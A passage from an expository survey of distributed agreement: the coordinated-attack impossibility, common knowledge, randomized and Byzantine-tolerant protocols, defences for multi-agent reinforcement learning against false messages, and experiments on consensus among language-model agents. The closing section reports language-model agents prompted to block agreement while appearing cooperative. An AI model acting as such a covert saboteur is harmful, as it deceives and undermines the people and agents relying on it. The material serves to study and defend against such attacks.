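Each general observes 1 if he is ready to attack and 0 if not. *Distributed Consensus with Link Failures* (Almeida, 2013) requires agreement, termination and *validity*, which means that both generals stay out if both observe 0, and both attack if both observe 1 and every message arrives. Validity is weaker than consistency because it lets two ready generals stay out if a single message is lost. Even so, no deterministic protocol can meet all three conditions.

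### Removing the last message

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes how the generals get stuck. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it reaches General B. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and can't count on A to attack until A confirms that too. However many confirmations they exchange, whoever sent the latest message can't be sure that the other will attack.

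This shows only that one way of exchanging messages fails, but Almeida proves that every deterministic protocol does. Suppose a deterministic protocol met all three conditions. If both generals observe 1 and every message arrives, termination and validity require both to decide to attack within some number of rounds, R. Losing every message after round R would not change this, because both have already decided. Almeida then alters this run in small steps. At each step, one general cannot detect the change and therefore still attacks.

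| Change to the run | Who can't notice | Why both still attack |
|---|---|---|
| A's message in round R goes missing | A | A has the same observation and has received the same messages, so it acts as before (determinism). B must decide (termination) and must match A (agreement). |
| B's message in round R goes missing too | B | the same premises, with the roles exchanged |
| the messages of round R − 1 go missing, then those of round R − 2, and so on | A and B in turn | the same premises. Nothing arrives later that could reveal the loss to its sender. |
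| B observes 0 instead of 1 | A | A has heard nothing from B, so it acts as before, and B must match it. |
| A observes 0 as well | B | B has heard nothing from A, so it acts as before, and A must match it. |

Both generals have now observed 0 and both attack, which validity forbids, so the protocol cannot exist. The proof extends to larger groups because the other agents can't detect when one agent misses a message in the last round in which any message arrives.

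The proof also assumes that any number of messages can be lost, because it uses a run in which none arrive. If the generals knew that at most f messages could be lost, each could send its observation f + 1 times. Each would then know the other's observation, and they could attack if both observations were 1.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the impossibility in terms of what the generals know about each other. In their definition, an agent knows a fact if it is true in every situation consistent with what the agent has seen. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

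They illustrate the difference between these levels with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because if her forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice works out from Bob's answer that he must see mud on her, and Bob reasons likewise, so when their father asks again, both say yes. If their father had told each child in private, neither would have learned anything.

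Two levels of "everyone knows" are enough for two muddy children, but no finite number is enough for the generals. Suppose a protocol never lets one general attack without the other. When A attacks, it knows that it is attacking and can infer that B is too. B can infer the same about A, so whenever both attack, both know it. Since this holds in every situation that either considers possible, each also knows that the other knows, and the argument repeats at every level. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) generalizes this result: agents that must act simultaneously need common knowledge of every condition their action depends on. For example, if the generals may attack only when both are ready, their readiness must be common knowledge.

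Messages that may go missing can't create common knowledge. When A's order arrives, B knows of the plan. When B's confirmation arrives, A knows that B knows. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, and the generals need infinitely many. Halpern and Moses prove that nothing becomes common knowledge in such a system unless it would have become so without any messages. With a shared clock, for example, it is common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. The generals could arrange beforehand to attack at five whatever they observe, but then they would attack even when neither was ready.

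Halpern and Moses show that even if the generals need not attack at the same time, no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually follow. Messages also cannot create common knowledge if they all arrive but may take arbitrarily long.

Even a small uncertainty about delivery times prevents common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or exactly one second later, and A sends B an undated message at noon. A can't be sure that B has it until one second past noon. B doesn't know whether the message took a second, so it can't tell when A became sure. Each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another second, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If A and B share a clock and A writes the sending time on the message, it becomes common knowledge one second after noon.

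Real clocks and networks are never this exact, so strictly speaking practical systems can't create common knowledge, yet they coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. When agents may act within a short interval of each other, a weaker state is enough, in which everyone learns the fact within that interval. Reliable broadcasts can produce this state, and it is sufficient for Byzantine agreement protocols that stop early, in which benign agents may decide at slightly different times.

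### The electronic mail game

*A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates the generals' problem as the claim that no mechanism can *guarantee* a coordinated attack. The generals might instead accept a small risk of an uncoordinated one. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) found that players who weigh such a risk against the possible gain may still fail to act together.

In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, the players are Lizzi and Joanna, and their two actions amount to waiting and attacking. Conditions are bad with probability 0.51 and good with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi sees which. In bad conditions, each earns 2 if both wait. In good conditions, each earns 2 if both attack, and a player who waits gets 0. A player who attacks alone loses 4 in either case.

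If conditions are good, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer automatically confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent. Suppose each message has a 10% chance of going missing.

1. **Joanna's computer has sent nothing.** Either conditions are bad (probability 0.51) or they are good and the message went missing (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). Bad conditions are about ten times as likely, and in those Lizzi waits. So Joanna waits.
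2. **Lizzi's computer has sent one message.** Either that message went missing (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Joanna never got it is therefore 0.1/0.19, or 53%, and in that case she waits. Attacking earns Lizzi at most 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 4, or about −1.2, so she waits.
3. **Joanna's computer has sent one confirmation.** There is again a 53% chance that it went missing. Lizzi is then in the position of step 2 and waits, so Joanna waits too.

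The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. If the chance of a loss were lowered to 1%, the computers would exchange a hundred messages on average in good conditions, but the players would still wait, because that is the only Nash equilibrium. If good conditions were common knowledge, attacking together would also be an equilibrium, earning each player 2. A large but finite number of levels of knowledge, which Rubinstein calls "almost common knowledge", can thus lead to quite different behaviour from common knowledge.

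The result depends on the payoffs. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 4, an attack is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player joins exceeds 4/6, but the chance in step 2 is at most 47%. If the loss from attacking alone were only 1, the required chance would fall to 1/3, and both players could attack as soon as one message had arrived.

The automatic confirmations also do harm. Without them, Lizzi could attack whenever conditions were good, and Joanna could attack whenever she got the message. Lizzi would earn an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.4 from attacking in good conditions, and neither player would gain by deviating. With confirmations, Lizzi expects a reply, and if none comes, the probability she assigns to Joanna having missed the message rises from 10% to 53%.

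### Information levels and a secret key

Varghese and Lynch (1996) found a way for generals to limit the risk of a split without knowing how likely messages are to go missing. Their protocol uses a random number, and it works for any number of agents:

1. The agents fix the number of rounds, R, in advance. Before the first message, one of them draws a *key*, a whole number from 1 to R, with equal probabilities.
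2. In every round, each agent sends all the others everything it knows, including the key if it knows it.
3. Each agent keeps track of its *information level*, which starts at 0. It rises to 1 once the agent has heard from every other agent, directly or through others. It rises to m + 1 once the agent knows that all the others have reached level m.
4. After round R, an agent attacks if it knows that everyone observed 1, it knows the key, and its level is at least as high as the key. Otherwise it stays out.

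Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that these levels measure nested knowledge. An agent at level 1 knows all the observations, and an agent at level 2 knows that everyone knows them. An agent at level 3 knows that everyone knows that everyone knows them. A coordinated attack with no risk would require infinitely many levels, but this protocol requires only a random finite number.

If no message is lost, each agent's level rises by 1 per round and ends at R. No key is higher than R, so ready agents all attack, as validity requires.

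If some messages go missing, the agents' levels can differ, but never by more than 1. Levels never fall, and to reach level 7, for example, an agent must first learn that all the others have reached level 6.

Suppose two ready generals, A and B, exchange messages for ten rounds. Every message sent in the first six rounds arrives, so both generals are at level 6. From round 7 on, all of A's messages are lost, while B's still arrive. A learns in round 7 that B has reached level 6, so A rises to level 7. B receives nothing more and stays at level 6.

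| Key | A, at level 7 | B, at level 6 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | attacks | attacks | 60% |
| 7 | attacks | stays out | 10% |
| 8 to 10 | stays out | stays out | 30% |

They split only if the key is above B's level but not above A's, and 7 is the only such number. Whichever messages are lost, at most one of the R keys can split the generals, so the chance of a split is at most 1/R. If both generals' messages had been lost from round 7 on, both would have stayed at level 6, and no key could have split them.

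Reducing the risk from 10% to 1% takes 100 rounds instead of ten. Lost messages also make the generals miss opportunities. In the example, they stay out with probability 30% even though both are ready.

### Why no protocol can do better

Varghese and Lynch also proved that, for every protocol, some pattern of lost messages gives at least a 1/(R + 1) chance of splitting the group. This bound was slightly below their own protocol's 1/R. In June 2026, Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised the bound to 1/R, which shows that the protocol is optimal.

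They require everyone to stay out if even one agent observed 0, a stricter form of validity that Varghese and Lynch's protocol also satisfies. For two ready generals, let ε be a protocol's greatest chance of a split under any pattern of losses. Within any one pattern, the generals' chances of attacking can differ by at most ε, because whenever one attacks and the other doesn't, they split. It follows that a general at level m attacks with probability at most mε:

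- **Level 0.** The general has heard nothing. The other may have observed 0, in which case he must stay out. Since he can't tell, his chance of attacking is 0.
- **Level 1.** The general has heard from the other, but for all he knows, the other has heard nothing and is at level 0. The other would then attack with probability 0, so his own chance is at most ε.
- **Level m.** For all the general knows, the other is still at level m − 1 and attacks with probability at most (m − 1)ε. His own chance is therefore at most mε.

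If every message arrives, both generals reach level R and must attack with certainty. Rε must therefore be at least 1, so ε is at least 1/R. With ten rounds, the chance of attacking must rise from 0 to 100% in ten steps, so at least one step must be 10 percentage points or more.

The older proof, as Aspnes presents it in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), allowed a general at level 0 to attack with probability ε, because it assumed only that the *other* general might have to not attack. This added one extra step and gave a bound of 1/(R + 1).

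The bound also assumes that every message in a round can be lost. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study a model in which at least one message always gets through, and they prove only that the risk is at least some constant divided by 3^R, which is 59,049 when R is 10. This result does not rule out a protocol with a far smaller risk.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

The 1/R guarantee holds against an adversary that chooses the agents' observations and blocks any number of messages, as long as it makes these choices without seeing the key. If it knew that the key was 7, it could block A's messages from round 7 on and make the generals disagree every time. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* allows an adversary that sees where messages travel but can't read them, so encrypting the messages would hide the key from an eavesdropper.

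Almeida criticizes this adversary as too strong to represent accidental losses and too weak to represent malice. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, the generals don't need a key. Each can repeat its observation for ten rounds and attack if it observed 1 and received a 1. Two ready generals then split only if exactly one of them misses all ten messages, which has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Over ten rounds, the key protocol guarantees only that the chance of a split is at most 1 in 10, because its guarantee must also hold if all of one general's messages disappear.

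Almeida suggests estimating how losses occur in practice. If a link loses no more than f messages in a row in 99% of cases, a deterministic protocol that relies on that limit will work correctly in those cases.

A malicious adversary may be able to read messages in transit and use the key to decide which to block. The protocol has even less protection against an agent that lies. Suppose A and B are ready and share a ten-round exchange with an attacker, X. For nine rounds, X claims to be at level 0, which keeps A and B at level 1. In round 10, X tells A that both B and X have reached level 9. A rises to level 10 while B stays at level 1, so A acts without B for nine of the ten possible keys. A secret random number can still help against lying agents if it determines when the exchange ends.

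## A protocol that hides which round is the last

An equivocating attacker that knows which round is the last can save its conflicting messages for that round, so letting agents withdraw over several rounds does not stop it. Mao and colleagues keep the number of rounds secret until the exchange ends. Their *(k, t)-protocol*, where *k* is the coordination threshold and *t* is the number of attackers, achieves partial agreement with a small risk of a split, and the designer can calculate that risk in advance.

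### The steps

1. Every agent sends its initial observation to all the others.
2. Each active agent counts the 1s it has, including its own. If it counts at least k + t, it stays active. Otherwise it withdraws for good.
3. Every agent sends 1 if it is still active and 0 if not.
4. A random source that all the agents share announces "continue" or "stop". After "continue", the agents return to step 2 and count the new messages.
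5. After "stop", each active agent acts if it counts at least k 1s among the new messages. All the others stay out.

Each pass through step 2 is a *filter round*. Every run has at least one, and nobody knows how many there will be.

An agent that counts k + t 1s in a filter round can be sure that at least k of them are true, because at most t are false. The cutoff at the end is lowered to k so that attackers can't break up a group of k or more active agents. Each agent in such a group counts at least k 1s even if every attacker sends 0.

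In the pack of five with one attacker and k = 3, the cutoff is 4 in the filter rounds and 3 in the final count. Each active predator counts all the active predators, plus one more if X sends it a 1.

| Active predators | 1s each can count | In a filter round | In the final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | it withdraws | it stays out |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | both withdraw | X chooses who attacks |
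| 3 | 3 or 4 | X chooses who stays active | all three attack |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | all stay active | all four attack |
| 5 | 5 or 6 | all stay active | all five attack |

Suppose A, B and C observe 1, and the pack has announced that there will be exactly two filter rounds. In the first round, X reports 1 to all three, so each counts four and stays active. In the second, X reports 1 to A and B but 0 to C, so C counts only three and withdraws. In the final count, X sends 1 to A and B again. Each counts three, which is enough at that stage, so two predators charge prey that takes three predators to catch.

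In a third filter round, A and B could have counted at most 3, below the cutoff of 4, so both would have withdrawn. X would still have spoiled the hunt, but nobody would have charged.

### Why a split must come in the last filter round

The same pattern holds for any k and t. What happens next depends only on how many agents are active.

- **k + t or more.** Every active agent counts at least k + t, so nobody withdraws in this filter round or any later one. In the end they all act, and there are more than enough of them.
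- **From k to k + t − 1.** If the exchange stops now, every active agent counts at least k, so they all act. If it continues, the attackers can choose who stays active, because an agent reaches k + t only with the help of false 1s.
- **Fewer than k.** Even if all t attackers send 1s, an agent counts at most k − 1 + t. If the exchange continues, all the active agents withdraw. If it stops, the attackers may be able to make some of them act, which would be mis-coordination.

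A group that starts with fewer than k active agents is safe, because the first filter round empties it. A group that starts with k + t or more is also safe. To cause a split, the attackers need a group that starts with at least k but fewer than k + t active agents, and they must bring it below k in the last filter round, because another round would empty it. The group can fall below k only once, since the number of active agents never rises.

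Before the source announces whether the exchange will stop, the attackers must send the messages that bring the group below k. If they send them in filter round j, they succeed only if the run has exactly j filter rounds. Their chance of success is therefore at most the probability of the most likely number of filter rounds. Choosing j at random doesn't help, since it only averages the chances for the different rounds.

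Mao and colleagues prove the same bound, but their printed proof puts groups of exactly k agents in the lowest range and concludes that the agents must all withdraw. This is wrong because k true 1s plus t false 1s reach the cutoff. The theorem holds if the lowest range contains only groups of fewer than k agents.

If a run is equally likely to have any number of filter rounds from one to five, the risk of a split is at most 20%. An attacker can't raise that risk by waiting for the fifth filter round, which must be the last, because in four runs out of five the pack has already hunted by then. The table shows what X can achieve against A, B and C if it keeps all three active until it attacks.

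| X strikes in filter round | Three predators hunt | The pack splits | Nobody hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

X can also prevent this hunt, with no risk of a split, by sending 0s from the start. Hiding the last round does not stop X from canceling a hunt when exactly three predators are ready.

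Lowering the risk takes more rounds. A 1% bound requires at least a hundred possible lengths and an average of at least 50.5 filter rounds. Making every length equally likely gives the shortest average for a given bound. If the source instead stopped the exchange with a 20% chance after each filter round, the bound would still be 20%, but the average would rise from three filter rounds to five. The bound resembles the 1/R limit for lost messages, but neither result follows from the other, because here every benign message arrives and the danger comes from lies.

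The random length affects only agreement. If all n benign agents observe 1 and n is at least k + t, none ever withdraws and all act, so the protocol satisfies consistency with certainty.

### What the guarantee depends on

The random source must send the same announcement to every benign agent. Suppose A, B and C are active and X sends only 0s. If A receives "stop" while B and C receive "continue", all three count three 1s, but A attacks and the other two withdraw. The agents can't vote on when to stop, because that vote would raise the original problem again. Mao and colleagues model their source on a randomized protocol that Michael Rabin published in 1983.

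*Secret sharing* is one way to build such a source. Before the hunt, a trusted dealer draws all the announcements and gives every agent a signed piece of each. It takes t + 1 pieces to reveal an announcement, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The attackers therefore can't read an announcement early, and they can't block it because the benign agents hold enough pieces to reveal it themselves. An attacker that obtained the dealer's list would know the last round and could split the pack whenever exactly three predators were ready.

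The protocol also needs a correct upper limit on the number of attackers. Suppose the pack allows for one but contains two, X and Y, and only A and B observe 1. If X and Y report 1 to both in every round, A and B each count four 1s every time. They stay active through any number of filter rounds and then attack. The attackers don't have to guess which round is last, so the risk rises from 20% to 100%. Allowing for too many attackers is safer, but it raises the cutoff and makes the pack miss more hunts.

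The pack also needs to estimate k correctly. If it underestimates k, it may hunt with too few predators, and if it overestimates k, it passes up hunts it could have won.

Lost messages also weaken the guarantee. With four active predators and a silent X, each predator counts exactly four. If B's message to A is lost, A counts three and withdraws. That leaves three active predators, a number at which X can choose who stays.

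### How close to half the group can be attackers

Consistency requires n ≥ k + t, so the whole group, attackers included, must have at least 2t + k members. Mao and colleagues conclude that their protocol can withstand up to 50% attackers, compared with 33% for protocols that aim at full agreement. How close the share of attackers can get to 50% depends on k. The table compares the smallest groups for k = 3.

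| Attackers | Smallest group, partial agreement | Share of attackers | Smallest group, full agreement without signatures | Share of attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 7 | 29% | 7 | 29% |
| 3 | 9 | 33% | 10 | 30% |
| 10 | 23 | 43% | 31 | 32% |
| 100 | 203 | 49% | 301 | 33% |

Partial agreement needs a smaller group only if there are at least as many attackers as agents required for the task (k). With one attacker, it needs a larger group because it rules out any hunt that fewer than three ready predators could join. The advantage also shrinks if k grows with the group. When the task takes half of the n benign agents, the number of attackers t can be at most n/2, so attackers can make up no more than a third of the group.

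The comparison with 33% applies to unsigned messages. With signatures, a group of 2t + 1 agents can reach full agreement, so it too can tolerate faults in almost half its members. If a designer already has signed messages, perhaps because the random source uses them, partial agreement adds little fault tolerance. Its remaining advantage is that not every agent has to take part.

The protocol cannot replace full agreement when a task needs everyone. Full agreement would require k = n, so that either nobody or all n benign agents may act. The protocol can't guarantee consistency at that setting, because n is less than k + t. In the pack of five, a silent X could cancel every hunt, because each predator would count at most five 1s, one short of the cutoff of 6.

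### A lower cutoff

A designer can lower the cutoff in the filter rounds to anything between k and k + t. The pack of five could use 3 instead of 4. Three ready predators would then always hunt, because each would count at least three whatever X sends. But X could also make two ready predators attack and fail by reporting 1 to both in every round. As with an underestimated t, X would not have to guess which round is the last.

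A lower cutoff is safe if the attackers send fewer false 1s than they could. If the cutoff exceeds k by some margin and no agent ever receives more false 1s than that margin, the original proof still works with the margin in place of t. Mao and colleagues tested this with six benign agents, two attackers and a task that requires four agents. The attackers sent 1s at random with a fixed probability. The table gives the average reward per step for some values of that probability.

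| Chance that an attacker sends 1 | Cutoff 4 | Cutoff 5 | Cutoff 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 80% | −0.068 | 0.030 | 0.004 |
| 100% | −0.191 | −0.087 | 0.052 |
| Average over all 11 settings | −0.008 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The lowest cutoff did best against attackers that mostly sent 0s, and the full cutoff of 6 did best against attackers that always sent 1s. Giving the agents different cutoffs raised the average slightly, to 0.008. None of these attackers adapted its messages to the agents, so the results don't show how a lower cutoff would do against an attacker that did.

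Lower cutoffs are more tempting when there are many targets. If the pack runs the protocol separately for each prey, X can tell each predator that it is ready for a different prey, so the pack has to guard every hunt against all t attackers. Mao and colleagues make this attack harder by adding a step after the first messages. The random source repeatedly shuffles which of an agent's messages goes to which recipient, and each recipient keeps only a value that appears in more than half of the shuffled versions. The shuffling doesn't affect a benign agent, because it sends everyone the same message. An attacker that names many different prey can no longer control who hears which name, and recipients discard most of its claims. If the cutoff exceeds k by a margin of λ, then with high probability at most 3t/λ hunts go wrong. With six attackers and a margin of 3, that is at most six hunts, however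 many prey there are.

Mao and colleagues also applied the protocol to a simulated network of sensors that track a moving target. A sensor that detects a new position proposes it to its neighbours, and those that accept it propose it to theirs. The protocol prevents a single attacker from getting an invented position accepted, provided that at least two adjacent sensors detect the target and no neighbourhood contains more than one attacker. In the simulation, the sensors' shared estimate followed the true position. The design still relies on ordinary Byzantine agreement for neighbours to agree on which position they are voting on.

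### Defences that agents learn

Researchers have also tried to train agents to cope with false messages. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to send the most harmful messages it could. In a game with three predators, the attacker cut the team's return by 40% in one version and 33% in another. They then trained a filter to detect suspicious messages and restore the originals, and the team recovered most of its loss. But when they froze the filter and retrained the attacker, the return fell again, by about 30% in the first version and 20% in the second.

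They responded by training the two sides in turn, a method that later work calls *recursive training*. Each new attacker learns to beat a mixture of the earlier filters, and each new filter learns to withstand a mixture of the earlier attackers. The resulting defence did somewhat better than a single filter, raising the expected return from 40.74 to 41.75 in one version of the predator game and from 31.91 to 35.38 in the other. It is not guaranteed to withstand an attacker that finds a new strategy.

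*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents AME (ablated message ensemble), a defence designed to work against any false message. AME trains an agent to act on a small random selection of the messages it receives. Once trained, the agent works out what it would do for every possible selection, counts each result as a vote, and takes the action with the most votes. For example, an agent with nine messages can form 36 pairs. If two messages are false, 15 of those pairs contain at least one of them, so any action with 16 or more votes has the support of at least one pair of true messages.

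In a game where nine agents search for food, an agent using AME earned about as much reward with one or two false messages as with none. Agents without a defence sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. Sun and colleagues measured one victim's reward at a time, which fits a guarantee about a single agent's action.

The guarantee does not ensure that agents act together. Suppose A, B and C observe 1, D and E observe 0, and each active predator treats every message as one vote. X sends 1 to A and 0 to B and C. A has three votes for attacking and two against, so it attacks. B and C each have two for and three against, so they stay out. At most one of the five votes can be false, so at least two true messages support each winning action. A therefore attacks alone even though all three actions satisfy the guarantee. When each selection contains one message, AME is in effect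 a one-round vote.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, criticize AME for a different reason. If only one teammate has seen the food, the true report is in the minority, and an agent that follows the majority will ignore it. In their method, ADMAC, each agent judges every message separately. The agent starts with its own preferences among the possible actions. Each message shifts those preferences, but the agent multiplies the shift by an estimate of the message's reliability, between 0 and 1. An agent that has just searched a place and found nothing can give almost no weight to a message that the target is there.

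The estimator is trained on examples in which a message is labelled reliable if it favours the action the agent would most likely have taken without an attack. Yu and colleagues trained it on two kinds of attack and tested it on four others, in three tasks with five agents each. ADMAC had the best overall results of the four methods they compared. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when a message contains information the recipient can't get elsewhere. A hunt depends on such messages, because A can see whether the prey is within its own reach but not whether X is ready to charge from the other side.

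### Tests against trained attackers

Mao and colleagues compared these methods with their protocol in eight tasks. In the predator games, an agent near the prey could propose to catch it, which counted as an initial observation of 1. If the protocol ended in favour of the proposal, the active agents tried to catch the prey. Otherwise, the agents that proposed it did nothing in that step. The agents learned how to move and when to propose, but the protocol's rules were fixed. In the Hallway tasks, several agents had to reach a destination at the same time. The other two tasks were the StarCraft fights with exploding creatures (banelings) and with close-range fighters (zealots).

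The agents first trained without attackers. The researchers then froze the agents and trained attackers to do as much damage as possible through messages alone. The *robustness percentage* is the team's performance under this attack divided by its performance without attackers. A team that scored 20 without attackers and 15 under attack would get 75%. A dash means the agents never learned the task well enough to test.

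| Task | n | k | t | (k, t)-protocol | AME | ADMAC | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prey | 4 | 2 | 1 | 96.1% | 62.4% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Two prey | 5 | 2 | 1 | 97.9% | 42.6% | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Four prey | 20 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 79.3% | – | 0% |
| One prey, large pack | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 54.1% | 16.5% |
| Hallway | 3 | 2 | 1 | 96.7% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Hallway, large group | 10 | 5 | 2 | 100% | 13.1% | 7.4% | – |
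| Banelings | 4 | 3 | 1 | 98.4% | 92.9% | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Zealots | 3 | 2 | 1 | 51.5% | – | – | 6.2% |

The protocol kept between 96% and 100% of the original performance in seven tasks, which is better than the theorem guarantees. The runs had at most five rounds, so the most likely length had a probability of at least 20%, and the theorem can't rule out a split in one run out of five. But X can cause a split only when the number of active agents is in the middle range, which is exactly two or three for 20 predators with k = 2 and t = 2. Mao and colleagues also kept the prey in fixed places to make the predator games easier to learn, which probably helped large groups gather. The tests therefore show that the protocol works well when groups have more agents than they need, but provide less evidence about the worst case.

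The zealots kept only about half of their performance, while the small Hallway task reached 96.7% with the same n, k and t. Unlike the Hallway agents, the zealots come under fire while they wait. If one of the three dies, the remaining two are fewer than k + t, and an attacker that sends 0s can stop every joint attack from then on.

According to Mao and colleagues, AME fell short because more than one action can have majority support, which leaves room for an attack. This fits the results in Hallway, where arriving separately is useless. The settings may also have hurt AME in the larger Hallway task, where each agent selected four messages at a time. With 11 messages, two of them false, 204 of the 330 possible selections contain a false one. But in the smaller task the agents selected one message at a time, so only one vote in three could be false, and AME still kept just 6.3%.

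For ADMAC, they blame an estimator trained on particular attacks and add that its developers had tested only minor disturbances. The claim about testing is doubtful, because Yu and colleagues set no limit on how far an attacker could change a message. A better explanation seems to be that information is hard to judge when only the sender has it.

The results for recursive training come from a reduced version of Xue and colleagues' method. The code was not public, and Mao and colleagues left out the message filter because they considered its assumption of small disturbances unrealistic. They only alternated between training the agents and training the attackers at fixed intervals. The final attacker was new to the agents and could study them without limit while they could no longer adapt, much like the attacker that beat the frozen filter in 2021.

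The comparison is also uneven because the protocol came with several rounds of messages, a shared random source and the correct values of k and t. The results show how much these help in tasks with a clear target and a known threshold. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not work in arbitrary environments. Attackers never made up more than a quarter of a group in these tests, so only the proof supports the claim that the protocol tolerates almost half. The agents were trained networks, and although Mao and colleagues suggest that language models could follow the protocol from simple instructions in a prompt, they did not test this.

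### Filtering messages and finding attackers

Two methods from 2026 address related problems. FRAC-MARL, by Lee and Panagou, is for honest agents whose links are under attack. The agents relay what they hear to their neighbours, and the adversary can corrupt up to F transmissions per time step. If at least r routes of one or two links connect agents A and B, where r is greater than 2F, A accepts B's message once it has r − F identical copies. With F = 1 and r = 3, A needs two copies, and a single corrupted transmission can't produce two false ones.

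The method also needs A to accept B's messages exactly when B accepts A's. If only two routes connect them, the adversary could leave both copies of B's message intact and corrupt one copy of A's, so that A accepts and B refuses. Lee and Panagou therefore require every pair of agents to have either at least r routes or at most r − 2F − 1, which here means three or more, or none, so that an attacker can't choose whether a message is accepted. A network's designer can meet this requirement by choosing the links, but a pack can't guarantee it because it doesn't control how many of its members will be near the prey.

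In one test, ten simulated robots learned to form a circle. With one or two corrupted transmissions per step, they received as much reward as robots that trained without an attack, while robots using three other methods received less. The robots used neural networks, which the proof does not cover. The guarantee would also fail if a robot itself sent a false message, because every relayed copy could then be identical and false.

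*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) tries to identify the attackers, which the (k, t)-protocol never does. The agents are traffic lights in a simulated city that have learned to exchange information. After a run, the method looks for lights whose patterns of action or communication differ from the rest, and ranks all the lights by suspicion. It is scored by the chance that a randomly chosen attacker ranks above a randomly chosen honest light, so guessing scores 0.5.

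With 100 lights, ten of them attackers, the score was 0.982 both when the attackers always showed the same phase and when they coordinated on one. Of the ten lights the method ranked most suspicious, between seven and eight were attackers. The method did much worse when the attackers acted on false readings of the traffic. Averaged over groups with 10%, 20% and 30% attackers, the score was 0.571 for reversed readings and 0.541 for random noise, little better than guessing. The method also received the number of attackers as input.

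When Murimi cut the communication links to lights flagged as attackers, traffic did not consistently improve, and in one case with random noise it got significantly worse. A ranking of this kind also needs a record of past behaviour, so it could help a pack decide whom to exclude later, but it can't protect A from a false message before the first charge.

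## Tests of agreement among language-model agents

Mao and colleagues' agents exchanged messages by fixed rules, but most tests of language models give the agents more freedom. Researchers describe the goal in a prompt, let the agents exchange messages for several rounds, and check whether they end with the same answer.

### Agreeing on a number

In the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed, a group must agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each benign agent starts with a random number and has no reason to prefer any number to another. A round has three steps:

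1. Every agent proposes a number and gives a short public reason for it, which all the others receive.
2. Every agent reads the proposals and votes to stop or to continue.
3. The game stops if at least two thirds of all agents vote to stop. If they don't, another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

The group reaches *valid consensus* if the game stops while all benign agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. A game that stops in any other state counts as invalid, and a game that reaches the limit counts as no consensus.

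Without attackers, a simple program could win every time. All agents see the same proposals, so they could all switch to the lowest number in round 2 and vote to stop. The language models reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 games without attackers. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of their games, and groups running the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Both models often ran out of time.

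Agents agreed less often when their prompt warned of possible attackers, even in games that had none. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 75.4% of games without the warning and in 59.1% when the prompt mentioned that the network might contain malicious agents. It also took about twice as long with the warning. However, the prompt without the warning told the agents that everyone was honest and that they should trust each other, so part of the difference may come from this reassurance.

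### Running out the clock

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to groups of eight benign Qwen3-14B agents. They prompted the attackers to keep the others from agreeing while appearing cooperative. Even one attacker made valid consensus much rarer. But attackers seldom led a group to an invalid result. Most failed games reached the 50-round limit instead.

The stopping rule favours this kind of failure, because attackers count toward the total number of agents and can always vote to continue.

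| Attackers | All agents | Votes needed to stop | Benign agents that can hold out without blocking the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four attackers, a single hesitant benign agent keeps the game going. The benign agents' prompt may have added to the hesitation. One line required *all* agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the benign agents. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for the attackers to agree.

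The attackers could not equivocate, so every agent still saw the same list. If the benign agents had all adopted its middle number, they would have agreed whatever the attackers proposed. But no rule could have guaranteed *valid* consensus, because a group this small can't always exclude an attacker's proposal when there are 51 possible numbers.

If a group of agents waits for a vote before acting, a timeout means it misses the chance to act. An invalid result could be worse. Invalid results include games in which benign agents stopped with different numbers, which is mis-coordination, and games in which they agreed on a number that none of them had started with.

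### Dropping the highest and lowest numbers

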